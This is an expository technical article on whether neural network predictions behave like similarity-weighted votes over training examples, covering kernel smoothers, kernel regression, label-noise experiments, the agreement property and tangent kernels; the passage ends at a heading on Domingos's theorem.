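# Neural network predictions as similarity-weighted votes over training examples

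## What is a weighted vote over training examples?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the answers attached to those examples. The trained network contains the parameters but not the examples. According to the weighted-vote hypothesis, the probability that the trained network gives each possible answer for a new input is close to the share of training examples with that answer, counting examples more heavily the more similar they are to the input.

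Loose versions of this idea are common. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong argued that language models are best understood as kernel smoothers (a statistical method that averages over similar past cases) and that comparing them to brains is misleading. His reason is that training text is sparse. He estimates that, quotations and clichés aside, there is less than a 0.1% chance that anyone has written a given string of twenty words before, so a model can rarely return a stored continuation and has to interpolate, "somehow". In Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Both accounts depend almost entirely on how similarity is measured, which neither author specifies.

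### Examples, labels and probabilities

A training example is an input paired with a label. For an image classifier, the input might be a photograph and the label "cat". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the original document, so one page supplies hundreds of examples. We write the training set as $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a new input as $x$.

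A trained classifier gives every label $y$ a probability $p(y|x)$, and these add up to one. The hypothesis is about these probabilities, and picking an answer from them is a separate step. An image classifier usually outputs the most probable label, while a language model often draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Two models that always choose the same most probable label may still disagree badly about its probability, as when one gives "cat" 51% and the other gives it 99%. Chen and Shah (2018) explain in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that a label's probability can vary wildly from one input to the next while staying above one half, which makes the label easy to get right and the probability hard to estimate.

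### From the nearest example to a weighted average

The simplest rule of this family is 1-nearest-neighbour, which finds the training example closest to the new input and returns its label. Chen and Shah trace the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* in the early eleventh century. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges began the mathematical analysis in 1951, and in 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with enough data, the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier.

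A single neighbour's label might be wrong, so the k-nearest-neighbour rule takes the $k$ closest examples and reports the fraction with each label. Useful values of $k$ lie between 1 and $n$, the number of training examples. At $k=1$ the rule reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, and at $k=n$ it ignores the input and always returns the label proportions of the whole training set.

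The k-nearest-neighbour rule still counts the closest example and the $k$-th closest equally, and ignores the next one entirely. In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a smoother arrangement. Choose a kernel, a function $K(x,x_i)$ that scores how similar two inputs are and never goes below zero, and let each example count in proportion to its score. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) gives the version for classification, which replaces each label by a 1 if it is the label in question and a 0 if it is not:

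$$p(y|x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)}$$

The numerator adds up the similarities of the examples labelled $y$, and the denominator adds up the similarities of all the examples. This ratio is the kernel smoother, or Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Chen and Shah compare it to an election in which every training example votes for its own label, but the votes have unequal weights.

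For example, a smoother might compare a new picture with three training images: a cat with similarity 0.9, another cat with similarity 0.6, and a dog with similarity 0.5. Dividing each similarity by the total, 2.0, gives the images 45%, 30% and 25% of the vote. These shares are the smoother weights, which multiply the training labels in the sum that gives the prediction. The cats' weights add up to 0.75, so the smoother gives "cat" a probability of 0.75 and "dog" 0.25.

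### What the width of the kernel does

Most kernels have a bandwidth, $h$, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K=\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. Halving $h$ multiplies the exponent by four, which raises every similarity to the fourth power. This shrinks low similarities by a larger factor than high ones, so 0.9 becomes 0.66 but 0.5 becomes 0.06.

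The table shows the three-image vote at four bandwidths. The last column uses a measure that *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) interprets as the effective number of nearest neighbours. For a single input, it is one divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Bandwidth | Vote shares (cat, cat, dog) | Probability of cat | Effective neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
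| Doubled | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| Original | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Halved | 0.77, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Quartered | 0.998, 0.002, under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 1.0 |

With a very wide kernel, the vote tends towards a plain headcount (two cats out of three, or 0.67). A very narrow kernel makes it a lookup of the nearest example, so a "lookup table" and a "weighted vote" are the same formula at different bandwidths. Bandwidth can also change which label wins. If the closest image were the dog and the other two were cats, "cat" would win by 0.55 to 0.45 at the original bandwidth but lose by 0.23 to 0.77 at half that bandwidth.

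In high dimensions, the number of training examples that contribute to a prediction can drop abruptly as the smoother's bandwidth narrows. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, analysed a smoother on points spread over a high-dimensional sphere, with the number of examples growing exponentially in the dimension. Exponentially many examples contribute to a prediction until the bandwidth falls below a critical value, after which only a few do.

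A classical weakness of kernel smoothers is that the number of examples needed to keep the error below a fixed level grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. This bound covers unfavourable cases, and real photographs are far from arbitrary points, but it still makes it unlikely that a good image classifier is a vote weighted by raw pixel distance. If there is a vote, similarity is probably measured on a more compact description of the image. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes networks that work this way. The network converts each input into a shorter list of numbers, and the classifier then takes a vote of the training labels, weighted by the similarity between these lists.

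A model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict by a broad vote among many neighbours. Modern networks can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and models that do so are called interpolating models. Averaging would normally blur individual labels, but Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin point out in *Deep learning* (2021) that a smoother interpolates at any bandwidth if its kernel goes to infinity at distance zero. At a training input, that input's own vote outweighs all the others, while a little farther away the prediction is an ordinary average over neighbours. Zero training error therefore does not show how broad the vote is.

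### Kernel regression is not a vote

A second method uses the same ingredients and often goes by the same name. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, warn that some authors use "kernel regression" for the smoother above (Chen and Shah do, for instance). Here the term means only the following. Let $D$ stand for the training inputs, $K(x,D)$ for the row of similarities between the new input and each of them, and $K(D,D)$ for the table of similarities among the training inputs themselves. Then

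$$f(x)=K(x,D)\,K(D,D)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the labels as ones and zeros. The smoother goes straight from similarities to an average. Kernel regression first solves a system of equations, to find coefficients that make the formula reproduce every training label, and only then adds up the similarities using those coefficients.

The result is still a weighted sum of training labels, with weights $K(x,D)K(D,D)^{-1}$. The Nadaraya–Watson sum is an average with positive weights that add to one, but *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) notes that sums of this general kind need not be.

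The weights can be negative, and they may not add up to 1. In the example with three images, suppose the two cats have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the dog has a similarity of 0.4 to the first cat and 0.3 to the second. Solving the equations gives weights of 1.10 for the first cat, −0.32 for the second and 0.16 for the dog, which add up to 0.93. The score for "cat" is 0.77 and the score for "dog" is 0.16.

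The second cat counts *against* "cat" because the new picture resembles it less than expected. The new picture is very similar to the first cat, and the first cat is very similar to the second, so one would expect a similarity of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between the new picture and the second cat, but it is only 0.6. Deleting the second cat raises the score for "cat" from 0.77 to 0.83. Relabeling it "rabbit" instead gives "rabbit" a score of −0.32 and "cat" a score of 1.10, neither of which is a probability.

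A kernel smoother with a fixed kernel behaves like an ordinary vote in that an additional training example labelled "cat" can never lower the probability of "cat", because it adds the same non-negative amount to the numerator and denominator. The distinction between kernel smoothing and kernel regression also matters in practice. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan note that kernel regression can learn some target functions from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with dimension. Evidence that a network resembles kernel regression is therefore not evidence that it resembles a vote, although both are called "kernel methods" and are easy to confuse.

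### The hypothesis and its four readings

With these definitions the claim can be exact. Take a trained model that gives label $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y|x)$, and a non-negative kernel $K$. The weighted-vote hypothesis is that

$$p_\theta(y|x)\approx\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i}K(x,x_i)}$$

for every label and for nearly all new inputs from the same source as the training data. A natural measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a network gives the three-image picture 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", it is 0.05 away from the vote.

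People who say that networks "are" votes over their training data may mean any of four things, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The weakest is algebraic: one can rewrite the network's output as a sum with a term for each training example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a result of this sort for gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which moves the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the error. In the limit of very small steps,

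$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)+b$$

with a kernel built from the way the parameters affect the model's output at each input over the course of training. Only a flaw in the proof could count against the theorem, and only a poor numerical match at realistic step sizes against its use in practice. Nothing about how the network behaves could, since the theorem covers a network that has worked out how to add and a network that has stored a list of sums. So I-have-a-sum-over-examples does not get anyone to memorisation, although Domingos moves quickly from one to the other, describing kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data". His coefficients $a_i$ can be negative, too, and he remarks himself that they change with the input $x$, which they do not in a typical kernel machine.

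A more interesting reading is statistical, that the outputs come in the proportions a vote would produce, however the network computes them. Nakkiran and Bansal tested something close to this. They relabelled 30% of the cats in a set of photographs as objects, then trained a network to sort the photographs into animals and objects until it fitted every label. The network classified roughly 30% of *new* cats as objects and mostly classified other animals correctly. They list two other outcomes one might have expected, small errors everywhere or moderate errors spread over all the animals, and either would have been evidence against the statistical reading. But they recorded only the chosen labels, not the probabilities. They also report the same kind of behaviour in kernel regression, which is not a vote, so matching proportions cannot establish that a network's predictions are votes.

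The causal reading concerns how the network's predictions change when the training data change. If the kernel is fixed, the size of each change can be calculated from the vote. In the three-image example, relabeling the dog as a cat should raise the prediction for "cat" by exactly the dog's share, 0.25. Deleting the second cat instead should lower it from 0.75 to 0.64. Testing this requires retraining the network on the altered data, or estimating the effect of retraining, and comparing the result with the calculated change. A mismatch is evidence against the causal reading, especially if the prediction moves in the wrong direction.

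A model can satisfy the statistical reading and fail this one, because the labels may help determine which inputs count as similar. Nakkiran and Bansal cite work showing that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, is equivalent to a Nadaraya–Watson smoother with a certain kernel. But each tree uses the labels to decide how to divide up the inputs, so relabelling some examples changes the weights as well as the votes. Curth and colleagues reserve the word "linear" for smoothers whose weights do not depend on the training labels, which excludes trees. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) similarly contrasts Nadaraya–Watson regression, where similarity is just distance between inputs, with a weighting scheme that learns its similarity from the labels. Neural networks also learn their similarity from the labels, because training changes their internal representation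 of the inputs (feature learning). A forecast that assumes a fixed kernel could therefore be wrong even if a vote describes each finished network very well.

The strongest reading is mechanistic, and holds that the network's internal computation compares the input with traces of particular training examples and tallies their labels. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), sketches a language model that would work this way. It finds the contexts in the training data that look like the present one, collects the words that came next, and samples from them. He then objects that the sketch leaves open what "similar" means for two contexts, and that a real model does not have access to its training data, only to a set of parameters much too small to store it all. The second objection is serious but not fatal.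 Domingos suggests that the parameters hold the examples in superposition, all added together, so that a single pass through the network matches the input against every one of them at once. Finding a procedure inside a network that produces the answer without using anything specific to particular examples, such as a circuit that adds digits and carries, would count against the mechanistic reading.

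Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Shalizi shows that attention is kernel smoothing, with the same formula. But attention averages over the tokens in the current prompt, so this result is not evidence of a vote among training examples.

### Why the similarity has to come first

Suppose someone is free to choose the kernel after seeing the network's predictions. Then the hypothesis is true of every classifier whatsoever, provided each label occurs at least once in the training set. Let $n_y$ be the number of training examples labelled $y$, and define

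$$K(x,x_i)=\frac{p_\theta(y_i|x)}{n_{y_i}}$$

The votes for $y$ then add up to $p_\theta(y|x)$ and all the votes together add up to one, so the smoother returns the network's probabilities exactly. If a broken network gave our cat picture 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", this recipe would assign the two cats similarities of 0.1 each and the dog 0.8, and the vote would still match the network's probabilities. It would also match a classifier that produced random probabilities.

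Nobody seriously proposes that kernel, but milder uses of the same freedom are easy to miss. Domingos observes that one can fold his coefficients into the kernel, which makes every coefficient equal to −1. The formula then looks simpler, but the supposed measure of similarity now depends on the training labels.

The claim therefore has content only if the kernel, once fixed, depends on the inputs alone and is fixed without using the predictions it is meant to explain. Pixel distance and similarity in another network's internal representation both meet this requirement. Tuning one bandwidth on one set of inputs and testing on another departs from it only slightly. Using the tested network's own internal representation is riskier, especially near the output, where the network may have arranged inputs largely by the answer it will give. Two inputs then count as similar because they get the same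 answer, so a good match is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* shows the difficulty in ordinary language. For example, it predicts that a language model should lose more of its skill than a person does when switching from chess to "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. This is a fair test because anyone can check beforehand that chess is common in the training data and chmess is rare. But the theory also allows a model to succeed at rare tasks that it can break down into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. Most tasks can be broken down into familiar pieces if one looks hard enough. Unless somebody scores a task's similarity to the training data before running the model, the theory can always explain a success by saying the pieces were familiar and a failure by saying they weren't.

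## Do trained classifiers reproduce the label proportions of similar examples?

If a network's outputs have the statistics of a vote, the network should repeat wrong labels from its training data on new inputs of the same kinds, at about the same rate. Researchers can add the wrong labels themselves, so they know what proportions to expect. Nakkiran and Bansal ran many such tests, starting with the mislabelled cats.

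### Planted errors come back on new images

The cat experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Labeling 30% of the cats "object" makes only 3% of all the training labels wrong. The network, a WideResNet image classifier, had learned to tell cats from other animals even though its training labels never identified cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal then kept all ten classes and relabelled a fraction $p$ of one class as another, for values of $p$ from 0 to 1. The most accurate possible classifier would predict the original class until $p$ passed one half, and the new class after that. The trained network's error rate instead rose roughly in proportion to $p$. In a harsher version, each class kept its label with probability 50% and took the labels of two other classes with probabilities 20% and 30%. The correct label was still the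 most common one in every class, so the best classifier would make no mistakes. On new images, the network came close to reproducing the rates at which each class had been given each label, including which pairs of classes were never mixed up.

Decision trees also reproduced label noise planted in a DNA sequence task, and a kernel method did so on handwritten digits.

Some of the tests used no planted noise. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a network learned to predict whether annotators had marked a face as attractive, and got about 20% of new faces wrong. Among people wearing lipstick, or among men, the share it called attractive was close to the share annotators had marked, although the network had received no labels for lipstick or sex. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes including 116 kinds of dog, the older network AlexNet picks the right class for only 56.5% of images but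 tells dogs from everything else 98.4% of the time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet classifies 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. It gets terrier-or-not wrong for about 9% of dogs, so that share could have been anywhere from roughly 14% to 31%. These results are decent evidence, but weaker than the tests with planted noise, because the errors of any classifier without a bias towards one label will roughly cancel.

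### Which groups of inputs count as similar

Nakkiran and Bansal decide in advance which inputs count as similar by using groups instead of a kernel. Let $L$ be a way of dividing inputs into groups, such as cat, dog and truck. $L$ is a *distinguishable feature* if the same kind of network, trained on $n$ randomly drawn inputs labeled with their groups $L(x)$, puts a new input in the right group with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This test doesn't use the labels of the original task.

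Their *feature calibration* conjecture covers interpolating models, which fit every training label. It says that for every distinguishable feature,

$$(L(x),f(x))\approx_{\varepsilon}(L(x),y)$$

where $f(x)$ is the label the model chooses and $y$ is the label that the data source would attach, noise included. The symbol means that the two tables of proportions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Both this and the agreement property discussed below are cases of what they call *distributional generalization*: a model's outputs on new inputs resemble its outputs on the training inputs as a whole distribution, and not only in the average error.

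The conjecture permits larger deviations than the experiments supporting it show. WideResNets sort CIFAR-10 into its ten classes with about 4% error, so for that division $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04. The mislabelled cats are only 3% of the data, so a network that erased the noise completely would be just 0.03 away from the noisy table, within the limit the conjecture allows. The test in which half of all labels are wrong is much more demanding, since erasing that noise would put the network 0.5 away.

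A plain fully connected network gets about 37% of CIFAR-10 images wrong and is poor at telling cats from dogs. When Nakkiran and Bansal repeated the cat experiment with one, the result no longer held. This fits the conjecture, which covers only groups that the model can learn. The conjecture is supposed to hold for "all natural distributions", but they say they do not know which distributions or classifiers qualify.

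### Why copying the nearest example has this effect

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, up to a small correction. For a new input $x$, this rule predicts $\hat{y}$, the label of the closest training example $\hat{x}$.

1. If $L$ is distinguishable for the nearest-neighbour rule, then $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are in the same group except with probability $\varepsilon$. Replacing $L(x)$ by $L(\hat{x})$ therefore changes the table of groups and answers by at most $\varepsilon$.
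2. Suppose that picking a random new input and moving to its closest training example gives nearly the same result as picking an input at random, to within $\delta$. Then $(L(\hat{x}),\hat{y})$ is nearly an ordinary labelled example, with the ordinary proportion of wrong labels.

Adding the two gives a gap of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. The argument depends on the regularity condition in the second step, but not on any assumption about the number of dimensions or how smoothly labels vary. The condition fails if a few training examples are the nearest neighbours of a large share of new inputs. For example, if one cat mislabelled as an object were the nearest neighbour of half of all new cats, the rule would call at least half of them objects, regardless of the overall noise rate.

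The proof does not apply to neural networks, and Nakkiran and Bansal list extending it as an open problem. They take the theorem as a hint that networks behave locally in some similar way.

### Drawing one label is different from counting them

The theorem also holds for a rule that picks one of the $k$ nearest examples at random, with equal or unequal probabilities, and returns its label. This rule is a randomized version of a kernel smoother. It returns each label with probability equal to that label's share of the weighted vote, so in the earlier example with two cats and a dog, it would answer "dog" a quarter of the time.

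The usual k-nearest-neighbour rule counts the labels and returns the most common one, which in that example is always "cat". Counting removes noise that drawing a label would preserve. The table gives the share of new cats that each rule would call objects when 30% of cats have the wrong label, assuming all the neighbours are cats and the labelling errors are independent.

| Rule | New cats called objects |
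|---|---|
| Label of one neighbour drawn at random | 30% |
| Winner among 3 neighbours | 22% |
| Winner among 11 neighbours | 8% |
| Winner among 25 neighbours | under 2% |

A single trained network is close to the top row. Nakkiran and Bansal found that taking the most common answer from several trained networks removes most of the noise, and that random forests and k-nearest-neighbour plurality behave the same way. All three methods violate the feature calibration conjecture. Nakkiran and Bansal's explanation is that each network acts like one draw from the labels near the input, so a plurality over many networks recovers the most common label.

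If predictions are similarity-weighted votes, many separately trained classifiers should split their answers to a single image in roughly the same proportions as the labels of similar training examples. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on handwritten digits, relabelling 40% of the zeros as ones and training 100 kernel classifiers on random samples of 5,000 digits. For each new digit, they compared the proportions of the classifiers' answers with the true label proportions, and the average gap was 0.036. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about a tenth of the digits are zeros. Classifiers that always answered "zero" for them would be off by 0.4 on those digits but by only about 0.04 on average across all digits. Nakkiran and Bansal call the evidence preliminary, and a breakdown for the zeros alone would be more convincing.

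"Drawing" is also a loose word for what one network does, because a trained classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture. Chance enters during training, through which images were in the training set, which of them had wrong labels, and the random starting values of the parameters. A wrong label presumably affects some region of inputs around the mislabeled image, and the network classifies new cats in that region as objects.

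### What the chosen labels imply about the probabilities

These experiments did not record probabilities, but because there were only two labels, the network must have assigned "object" a probability above 0.5 for every cat it called an object.

If the network's probabilities had matched a broad vote among hundreds of similar cats, every new cat would have got about 0.3 for "object", and the network would have called all of them animals. Instead, it called about 30% of them objects, so its probabilities for those cats were at least 0.2 away from the broad vote. If it was nearly certain every time, the average gap over all cats was about 0.42. The result is therefore evidence against a broad vote in these networks, even though it looks like the best support for voting. A narrow vote, in which one or a few examples settle the answer, remains possible.

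Training gives some reason to expect classifiers to make nearly certain predictions. It usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training label. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses the extreme case in which every possible input appears once, with a single label drawn from noisy proportions. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1, whatever the proportions were. This case has no unseen inputs, so it doesn't directly show how a model behaves between training examples.

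Networks that have not fitted the noise may reproduce the label proportions in their probabilities. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that networks are typically calibrated on their own training data, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. They also found that calibration gets worse on new data by no more than the error rate does. A network with zero training error on noisy labels has a large difference between its training and test errors, so this bound allows it to be very overconfident on new data. A network stopped earlier may have almost no difference, so its calibration would worsen very little. It could give "object" a probability near 0.3 for every cat and still call them all animals. A broad vote would then describe its probabilities well, even though its choices showed none of the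 noise. Calibration alone would not establish this, because it is an average over all inputs with the same confidence.

Nakkiran and Bansal examined networks' predictions during training. Early on, a network has not yet fitted the deliberately planted wrong labels and makes few of the same errors on new images. As it fits more of the wrong labels, it makes the same confusions on training images and new images at nearly the same rate. Kernel methods show the same pattern when regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions, keeps them from fitting the wrong labels. The full conjecture therefore fails for networks whose training stops early, but a weaker version holds, in which behaviour on new inputs follows behaviour on the training inputs.

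### Does more data make the noise go away?

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that real networks usually show *tempered* overfitting, where the error settles above the best possible level as data grow but stays below that of random guessing. In *benign overfitting*, a network with enough data would fit each wrong label in a tiny region and get everything else right. In the *catastrophic* case, the network would do no better than random guessing.

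Mallinar and colleagues trained WideResNets to zero training error on telling animals from vehicles, varying the amount of label noise and the size of the training set. As the training sets grew, the curve of error on correctly labelled test images against the noise rate approached a line with a slope of about one. Ten per cent noise therefore lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, as would copying the label of one neighbouring training example. Label noise still caused errors in a task where the correct answer was the same for every input. On a task with photographs of digits, networks whose training was stopped early came close to zero error. Mallinar and colleagues point out that many other curves were possible and that no theory explains the slope of one.

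*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) repeats the basic observation with another network, ResNet18, which fits nearly all the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels but becomes less accurate on clean images as the label noise increases. This replicates only the loss of accuracy, since overall accuracy does not show whether the errors fall on the right groups in the right proportions.

For an actual kernel smoother the mathematics is fairly complete. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied a two-label vote in which an example at distance $r$ has weight $1/r^{\beta}$. The vote is interpolating for any positive $\beta$. In $d$ dimensions, with plenty of data, the $i$-th nearest example has a weight of roughly $1/i^{\beta/d}$, and everything depends on how $\beta$ compares with $d$:

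- If $\beta>d$, the weights have a finite total and a few neighbours dominate. Wrong labels spoil the areas around them, and overfitting is tempered.
- If $\beta=d$, the total grows without limit, but slowly. Enough neighbours take part to average out the noise, and overfitting is benign.
- If $\beta<d$, distant examples have too much influence, and for some tasks the error stays large even with very little noise.

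At $\beta=2d$, for instance, the weights are close to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the nearest example gets about 61% of the vote. That is more than all the others combined, so the winning label is almost always the nearest example's label and the slope is close to one. But the vote shares still depend on several examples. A slope of one therefore suggests that few examples decide the winning label, but it does not determine the probabilities.

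Kernel regression, which is not a vote, can be less sensitive to noise than copying the nearest neighbour when it predicts numbers instead of labels. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that with one common kernel in $d$ dimensions, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error of about $\sigma^2/d$, compared with the full $\sigma^2$ from copying the nearest neighbour.

Some proofs now exist for neural networks too, but they assume idealised ways of choosing the network. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers the smallest network that fits a set of noisy labels and a randomly drawn network that fits them. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives a guarantee for predicting numbers when someone has corrupted a constant fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels. The guaranteed error levels off at around $W\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $W$ is the width of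 the network. Neither result proves feature calibration, which is a claim about where the errors fall.

### Two networks agree about as often as each is right

Nakkiran and Bansal also compared networks with each other. They split the training data into two parts, trained one network on each, and counted how often the two chose the same label for a new image. This rate was close to the accuracy of either network. They call this the *agreement property*. In practice, two networks that are each right on half the images in a ten-class task agree on about half of them. They would agree on about 28% if their mistakes were unrelated, and on all of them if their mistakes were identical.

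If networks drew their answers at random from the labels of similar training examples, two networks would agree with each other as often as each one is right. Suppose many new pictures each have neighbours that are 75% cats and 25% dogs, and the new pictures are cats and dogs in the same proportions. Each network is then right with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Two networks that draw independently agree with the same probability, because the true label is like another draw from the same proportions.

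On any single picture, however, the two rates differ. The two networks agree 62.5% of the time whether the picture is a cat or a dog, but each is right 75% of the time on a cat and only 25% of the time on a dog. Nakkiran and Bansal found a mismatch of this kind when they trained 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers on small sets of CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over images, accuracy and agreement differed by only 0.008, but the average absolute difference on a single image was 0.133. The images also did not divide into easy ones that every model gets right and hard ones on which every model guesses at random, a simpler explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal had considered.

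Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, showed that retrained networks disagree with each other as often as they err, on average, if they are calibrated as a group. This is a much weaker condition than drawing labels by lottery. It means that if a fraction $q$ of the networks call certain images "cat" and the rest call them "dog", a fraction $q$ of those images really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree on those images with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also their average error. The proof does not depend on how the models work, so the agreement property is not specific to votes. It also holds for a single calibrated network that draws labels at random from its own probabilities.

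They trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting values. The average error was 33.7%, and the two networks disagreed on 30.7% of new images. Varying only the order of the training images gave an average error of 33.5% and disagreement on 30.2% of new images. A vote with a fixed kernel has no random element, so it would give identical answers both times. If each of these networks is a vote, each has its own measure of similarity, and no single kernel chosen in advance can closely match both on the images where they disagree.

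Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, and gave a much shorter proof. They also objected that the method is circular, because it is meant to estimate the error rate without labels, but checking that the networks are calibrated on the new data requires labels. In their test with 25 WideResNets, calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method requires knowing beforehand that calibration holds. The agreement property is therefore a robust observation about averages on familiar kinds of data, but fairly weak evidence about voting.

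### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Small language models trained on sums with some wrong answers did not reproduce that error rate on new sums. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers after replacing 5% of the answers with random wrong ones. After training, the model had memorised almost all the wrong answers but still answered new sums almost perfectly. A model that copied labels from similar sums should have got about 5% of the new ones wrong. This difference of about five percentage points is smaller than in the image experiments, but Du and colleagues report similar results with 10% wrong answers.

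This appears to contradict feature calibration, since the model can clearly learn the correct answer. One could reply that artificial sums are not a "natural distribution", but then the conjecture needs a definition of that phrase to remain a substantive claim.

Part of the explanation may be that the model attaches each wrong answer to one particular sum rather than to a region of similar sums. Early in training, it gave the correct answer even to sums with wrong labels, and only later switched to the memorised wrong answers. After the switch, the correct answer could still be detected in the second layer. When the researchers converted that layer's activity directly into an answer for these sums, the first digit was correct about 50% of the time and matched the memorised wrong answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The memorised answers also depended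 on information spread over several parts of the input and on intermediate results of the ordinary calculation, unlike entries in a lookup table.

Much heavier noise does damage the network's answers, but it doesn't necessarily destroy what the network has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113), with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. They then kept only the strongest repeating wave pattern in each neuron's weights and discarded the rest. The stripped-down network was nearly perfect on new problems even at 80% noise, and most of the memorised errors were in the discarded part.

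At that noise level, a single label drawn from training problems with the same correct answer would be right 20% of the time. Choosing the most common label among those problems would almost always give the right answer, because each of the 112 wrong labels has only about 0.7% of the votes. The stripped-down network is therefore as accurate as a vote over all those problems, although the full network is much less accurate. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports a related effect in deep networks trained on corrupted labels. Their intermediate layers retain a surprising amount of usable information about the correct labels even when the final answers are poor.

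## Can a trained network be rewritten as a sum over its training examples?

In its basic form, gradient descent changes a network's parameters only in response to training examples. We can therefore trace every change in the network's output back to those examples, and write its final output as its starting output plus one term for each example. It is harder to work out whether those terms resemble votes.

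### How one example moves the output for another

Suppose a training step changes the parameters slightly so that the output for an input $x'$ goes up. The output for another input $x$ will usually move too, because both depend on the same parameters. The tangent kernel measures how strongly the two outputs move together:

$$K_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

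The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ lists how fast the output for $x$ changes as each parameter changes. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. A step that raises one output also raises the other if the tangent kernel is positive, leaves it unchanged if the kernel is zero, and lowers it if the kernel is negative. Unlike the tangent kernel, the kernel in a vote is never negative.

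The model $f(x)=wx$ has one parameter, $w$. Its gradient at $x$ is $x$, so its tangent kernel is $x\,x'$. Inputs 3 and 2 have a similarity of 6, while −3 and 2 have a similarity of −6. The kernel doesn't depend on $w$, so these similarities stay the same throughout training. In most neural networks the gradients depend on the parameters, so the similarities change as the network learns.

Very wide networks, whose layers have very many units, are an important exception. Morel, Guo and He (2026) explain in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* that the tangent kernel of such a network hardly changes during training if the network has suitable starting values. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed at its starting value. This result goes back to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), who introduced the name "neural tangent kernel". Networks of ordinary width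 usually depart from this behaviour.

A constant kernel makes it possible to solve for the trained network exactly. Suppose that training minimises squared error and that all the outputs start at zero. After training for a time $T$,

$$f_T(x)=K(x,D)\,K(D,D)^{-1}\left(I-e^{-T K(D,D)}\right)\mathbf{y}$$

where, as before, $D$ stands for the training inputs and $\mathbf{y}$ for their labels. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the exponential term shrinks towards zero as training goes on. What remains is kernel regression. So in the one case where theory guarantees a similarity fixed before training, a fully trained network is kernel regression and not a vote. Very early in training, the label weights are approximately $T\,K(x,D)$, in proportion to the similarities. That is closer to a vote, but without the division by the total that turns votes into shares, and with negative similarities still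 possible.

### Domingos's theorem

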